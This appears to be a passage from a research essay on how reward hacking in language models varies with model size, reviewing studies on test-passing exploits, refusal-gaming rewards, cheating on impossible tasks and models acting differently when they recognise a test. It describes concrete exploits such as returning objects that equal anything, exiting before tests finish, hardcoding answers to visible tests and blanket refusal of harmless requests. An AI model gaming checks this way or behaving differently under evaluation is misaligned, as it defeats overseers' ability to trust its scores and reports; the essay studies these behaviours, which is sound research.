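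A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also arise without any exploitation. Suppose each feature of a program works with probability p, independently of the others, and a visible test needs one feature to work while a hidden test needs five. A model with p = 0.99 passes 99 per cent of the visible tests and 95 per cent of the hidden ones. A weaker model with p = 0.95 passes 95 per cent of the visible tests and 77 per cent of the hidden ones, so its gap is 18 points instead of 4.

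Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had written each feature as a separate piece that could not work with the rest. The most blatant exploit was a "compiler" that recognized the visible test programs and printed stored answers. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the program with the higher visible score.

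Such failures could be larger on longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is a clear case of neglect. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, working towards a suite of over 900 test programs. On the hidden tests in SpecBench, the compiler handled over 97 per cent of the valid programs that combined several features. Its main weakness was that it accepted invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, because the original suite never tested for this. The same model could presumably have written the missing checks if the original suite had tested for them.

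### One family at four sizes

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to varying size alone in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four models from the Qwen3-VL family, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received an image and a question, and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A model with 235 billion parameters then judged which responses were exploitative, such as those that refused a harmless request or ignored the image.

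The researchers compared three rewards. The first scored only whether the model refused or answered. The second also gave credit for words that appeared in a reference answer, and the third added credit for naming things in the image. The table shows the percentage of responses judged exploitative after training.

| Parameters | Refuse or answer only | With reference answer | With image keywords too |
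|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Exploitation falls with model size under every reward, but it doesn't disappear. Under the first reward, the rate changes by less than a point between 8 and 32 billion parameters, which is well within the sampling error for 320 test questions. At 32 billion parameters, 55 per cent of responses under the first reward and 26 per cent under the second were still worse than those the model had given before reinforcement learning.

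The first reward's point values may explain why small models did so badly. On a risky request, refusing scores 3 points and answering loses 3. On a harmless one, answering scores 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5. If a model thinks a request is risky with probability p, refusing beats answering by an expected 6p − 3(1 − p) points, which is positive whenever p is above one third. The training set had 234 risky requests and 415 harmless ones, so 36 per cent were risky. A model that could not tell them apart would score highest by refusing everything, averaging about 0.12 points, compared with about 2.04 for a model that could always tell them apart. The reward also subtracts 0.01 points per word, which further favours short refusals.

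Larger models are probably better at recognizing harmless images, so honest behaviour earns them more reward. The decline in the table could therefore come entirely from better perception rather than from less competition between tasks for capacity. Changing the reward also had a large effect at a fixed model size. In the smallest model, giving credit for matching the reference answer cut the exploitation rate by 17 points.

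Yao and colleagues also ran a harsher test, in which one exact sentence of refusal earned 5 points whatever the question and most other responses lost 1, so understanding the image brought no advantage. Across models from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the exploitation rate stayed between 67 and 68 per cent with one training algorithm and between 48 and 53 per cent with another. With the third, DAPO, it fell from 67.2 per cent in the smallest model to 45.5 per cent in the largest. Yao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that small models lack the representational capacity to keep their answers varied under DAPO. A general shortage of capacity should also have affected the results under the other two algorithms.

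The comparison between sizes has two smaller weaknesses. The judge belongs to the same family as the models it judged. The researchers compressed only the smallest model's parameters to 4 bits during its supervised stage, so its high rate may not be entirely due to its size.

### A size at which exploitation begins

In another experiment, exploitation rose with model size. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5 coding models on competition problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three loopholes. A solution could return an object that tests as equal to anything, stop the program before the tests finished, or change the test settings. A complete test program measured the true reward. They counted a solution as an exploit if its proxy reward was at least 0.8 and its true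 reward was almost zero.

They also measured whether a model understood the loopholes. They showed it a fixed set of exploits and asked whether each solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the problem. The last column gives the share of exploits for which the model answered all three questions well.

| Parameters | Exploit rate after training | Exploits the model understood |
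|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% | 10% |
| 7 billion | 48% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 78% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, but the smallest model also used some exploits, and three sizes are too few to show whether the change between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters is sudden or gradual. They list a 32-billion-parameter model among those they trained but give no exploit rate for it, so the trend could level off or reverse at larger sizes. Size may also not explain the whole difference between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 62 per cent was reported for the base version, while the main 14-billion-parameter model had been trained to follow instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version with that training scored 74 per cent.

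The order of events in the 14-billion-parameter model fits an explanation based on skill. The model first learned to judge whether solutions were correct, then to predict what the test program would accept, and then to explain how an exploit works. About 60 training steps later, it began to use exploits frequently. The share of solutions that passed the complete tests rose to 49 per cent around step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent.

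Understanding a loophole didn't determine how often a model used it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to follow instructions understood 82 per cent of the exploits, more than the larger Qwen model, but its exploit rate was only 48 per cent. Beigi and colleagues think its earlier safety training may have reduced its exploit rate.

### Two abilities that grow together

These results are compatible because a larger model is more likely both to solve a task properly and to find a way of passing without solving it. Whether exploitation rises or falls with size depends on which ability grows faster.

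The idealized account of training with a pass-or-fail reward, in which passing answers keep their original proportions, makes this precise. If a model initially solves a task honestly in a share h of attempts and passes through a flaw in a share e, exploits end up as

e / (h + e)

of its answers. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model solve a moderate task honestly in 5, 20 and 80 per cent of attempts, and a hard task in 1, 2 and 3 per cent. Every model stumbles on an obvious flaw in 5 per cent of attempts. A subtle flaw turns up in 0.05, 2 and 5 per cent.

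| Model | Moderate task, obvious flaw | Moderate task, subtle flaw | Hard task, subtle flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| Medium | 20% | 9% | 50% |
| Large | 6% | 6% | 63% |

Exploitation falls with model size in the first column, as in Yao and colleagues' experiment, where refusing was an obvious option for every model. It rises in the last column, as in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, where the problems were difficult and the loopholes required some knowledge of programming. In the middle column, it rises and then falls, so a study that covered only part of the size range could report either trend.

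The formula leaves out much of real training. For example, Beigi and colleagues' reward gave partial credit, so an exploit that passed every test scored higher than an honest solution that passed most of them, and training would then raise exploits above their original share. But the formula produces a decline in exploitation with model size even though it contains no limit on capacity. Such a decline is therefore not evidence that small models exploit measures because they lack capacity.

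Task difficulty also affects exploitation in models that have finished training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and automatically recorded when a model used one. They made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses in a word puzzle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi or shuffling a sliding puzzle more. Across most of the five models and three games, exploitation rose steadily with difficulty. Thaman had found the same effect. A model can therefore seem to exploit less than its predecessor only because the same tasks are easier for it.

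### Comparisons between public models

Much of the evidence people cite about capability and exploitation compares models from different companies. Roth and colleagues tested 12 such models on 21 games. The exploit rate (the share of runs with at least one exploit, averaged over four kinds of loophole) ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. This rate had little to do with how well the models played. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B had nearly the same exploit rate (9.5 and 9.0 per cent), although Claude had the highest win rate without exploits and Gemma the lowest. Across all 12 models, the correlation between average exploit rate and average win rate without exploits is about 0.3, and it falls to 0.1 when Gemma is excluded.

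The ranking of the models also depends on the loophole. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60 per cent of runs, the highest rate of any model, but exploited a bug in the game's code less often than most. Zhao and colleagues report a similar reversal in an earlier study included with SpecBench. On tasks to speed up programs for graphics chips, Claude Opus 4.5 improved the visible score without improving real performance in 84 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.1-Codex did so in 70.5 per cent. On scheduling and packing problems, the rates were 33 per cent for Claude and 56 per cent for GPT.

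*EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring an effect of size from comparisons like these, because the models also differ in training, prompting, architecture and the tasks they attempted. Thaman's two DeepSeek models are the same size but had very different exploit rates, which shows how much training alone can matter. Across public models, such differences could easily hide a real effect of size or make one appear where none exists.

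Successive models from one company seem to offer a better comparison, and recent ones from Anthropic exploit less. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates for tasks that have no honest solution. On impossible programming problems, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5 per cent of the time and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 45.0 per cent. With an instruction not to cheat, the rates were 20.0 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. On impossible computer-use tasks without that instruction, they were 13.3 and 24.0 per cent. A stronger tendency to admit failure, perhaps from changes in training, is a more likely cause of these declines than greater skill, which can't explain them directly because the tasks are impossible at any skill level.

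Tests from outside the company suggest the same for newer models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on a benchmark still under development, against about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. But Fable 5.2 may cheat less partly because it is better at recognizing tests. In one environment where it did cheat, adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, while the same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in the grader for a separate task. The author calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

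Anthropic's measurements also suggest that newer models respond more to being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. In 43 per cent of audit conversations, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made. For three earlier models, the share was 32 to 36 per cent. As this awareness increases, a low exploit rate in a recognizable test is weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

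Different model names can also refer to the same network. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Comparing successive releases is therefore a poor substitute for comparing models of different sizes.

### Isolating the effect of capacity

A clean test of the capacity account would use one family of models, with the same data, reward and amount of training at every size. It would also control for two abilities that grow with size, solving the task honestly and finding the exploit. Researchers could choose tasks that even the smallest model solves honestly, and show every model the exploit before reinforcement learning begins, much as Khalifa and colleagues did with supervised examples. Any remaining effect of size would be easier to attribute to capacity.

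The test would also need a control group in which the reward covers the quality that the proxy omits. If a small model lacks capacity, adding that quality to the reward should lower its score on the original measure, but a large enough model's score should not fall. The capacity account also predicts that when only the proxy is rewarded, the omitted quality declines less in larger models, and hardly at all once more capacity would barely raise the reward. If the decline is instead due to a flaw in the measure, extra capacity should make no difference, because an exploit that scores higher than honest work will keep replacing it at any model size.

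Researchers could also keep the base model the same and vary only the rank of the adapter they train. This changes how much the model can learn without changing what it already knows. A smaller adapter might learn the exploit more slowly, so researchers would still have to introduce the exploit to every model in advance.

None of the experiments described here does all of this. Yao and colleagues kept the model family, rewards and adapter rank the same, but their larger models probably also understood the images better. Beigi and colleagues used the same rewards and training budget at each size, but their larger models were better at finding loopholes. Gao and colleagues compared two model sizes and found over-optimization at almost the same point in both, but they had neither the control group nor a measure of what each network had room for.

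Beigi and colleagues, however, directly tested whether one network had room for both honest solutions and exploits. They took the 14-billion-parameter model when exploits made up 40 per cent of its solutions, and replaced the flawed reward with the true one. Within 20 steps, exploits had fallen to 6 per cent and honest solutions were recovering towards 49 per cent, but the model's understanding of the exploits was about the same as before. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed reward, and frequent exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The network had evidently kept the knowledge needed for both kinds of solution, and the reward determined which one it produced.
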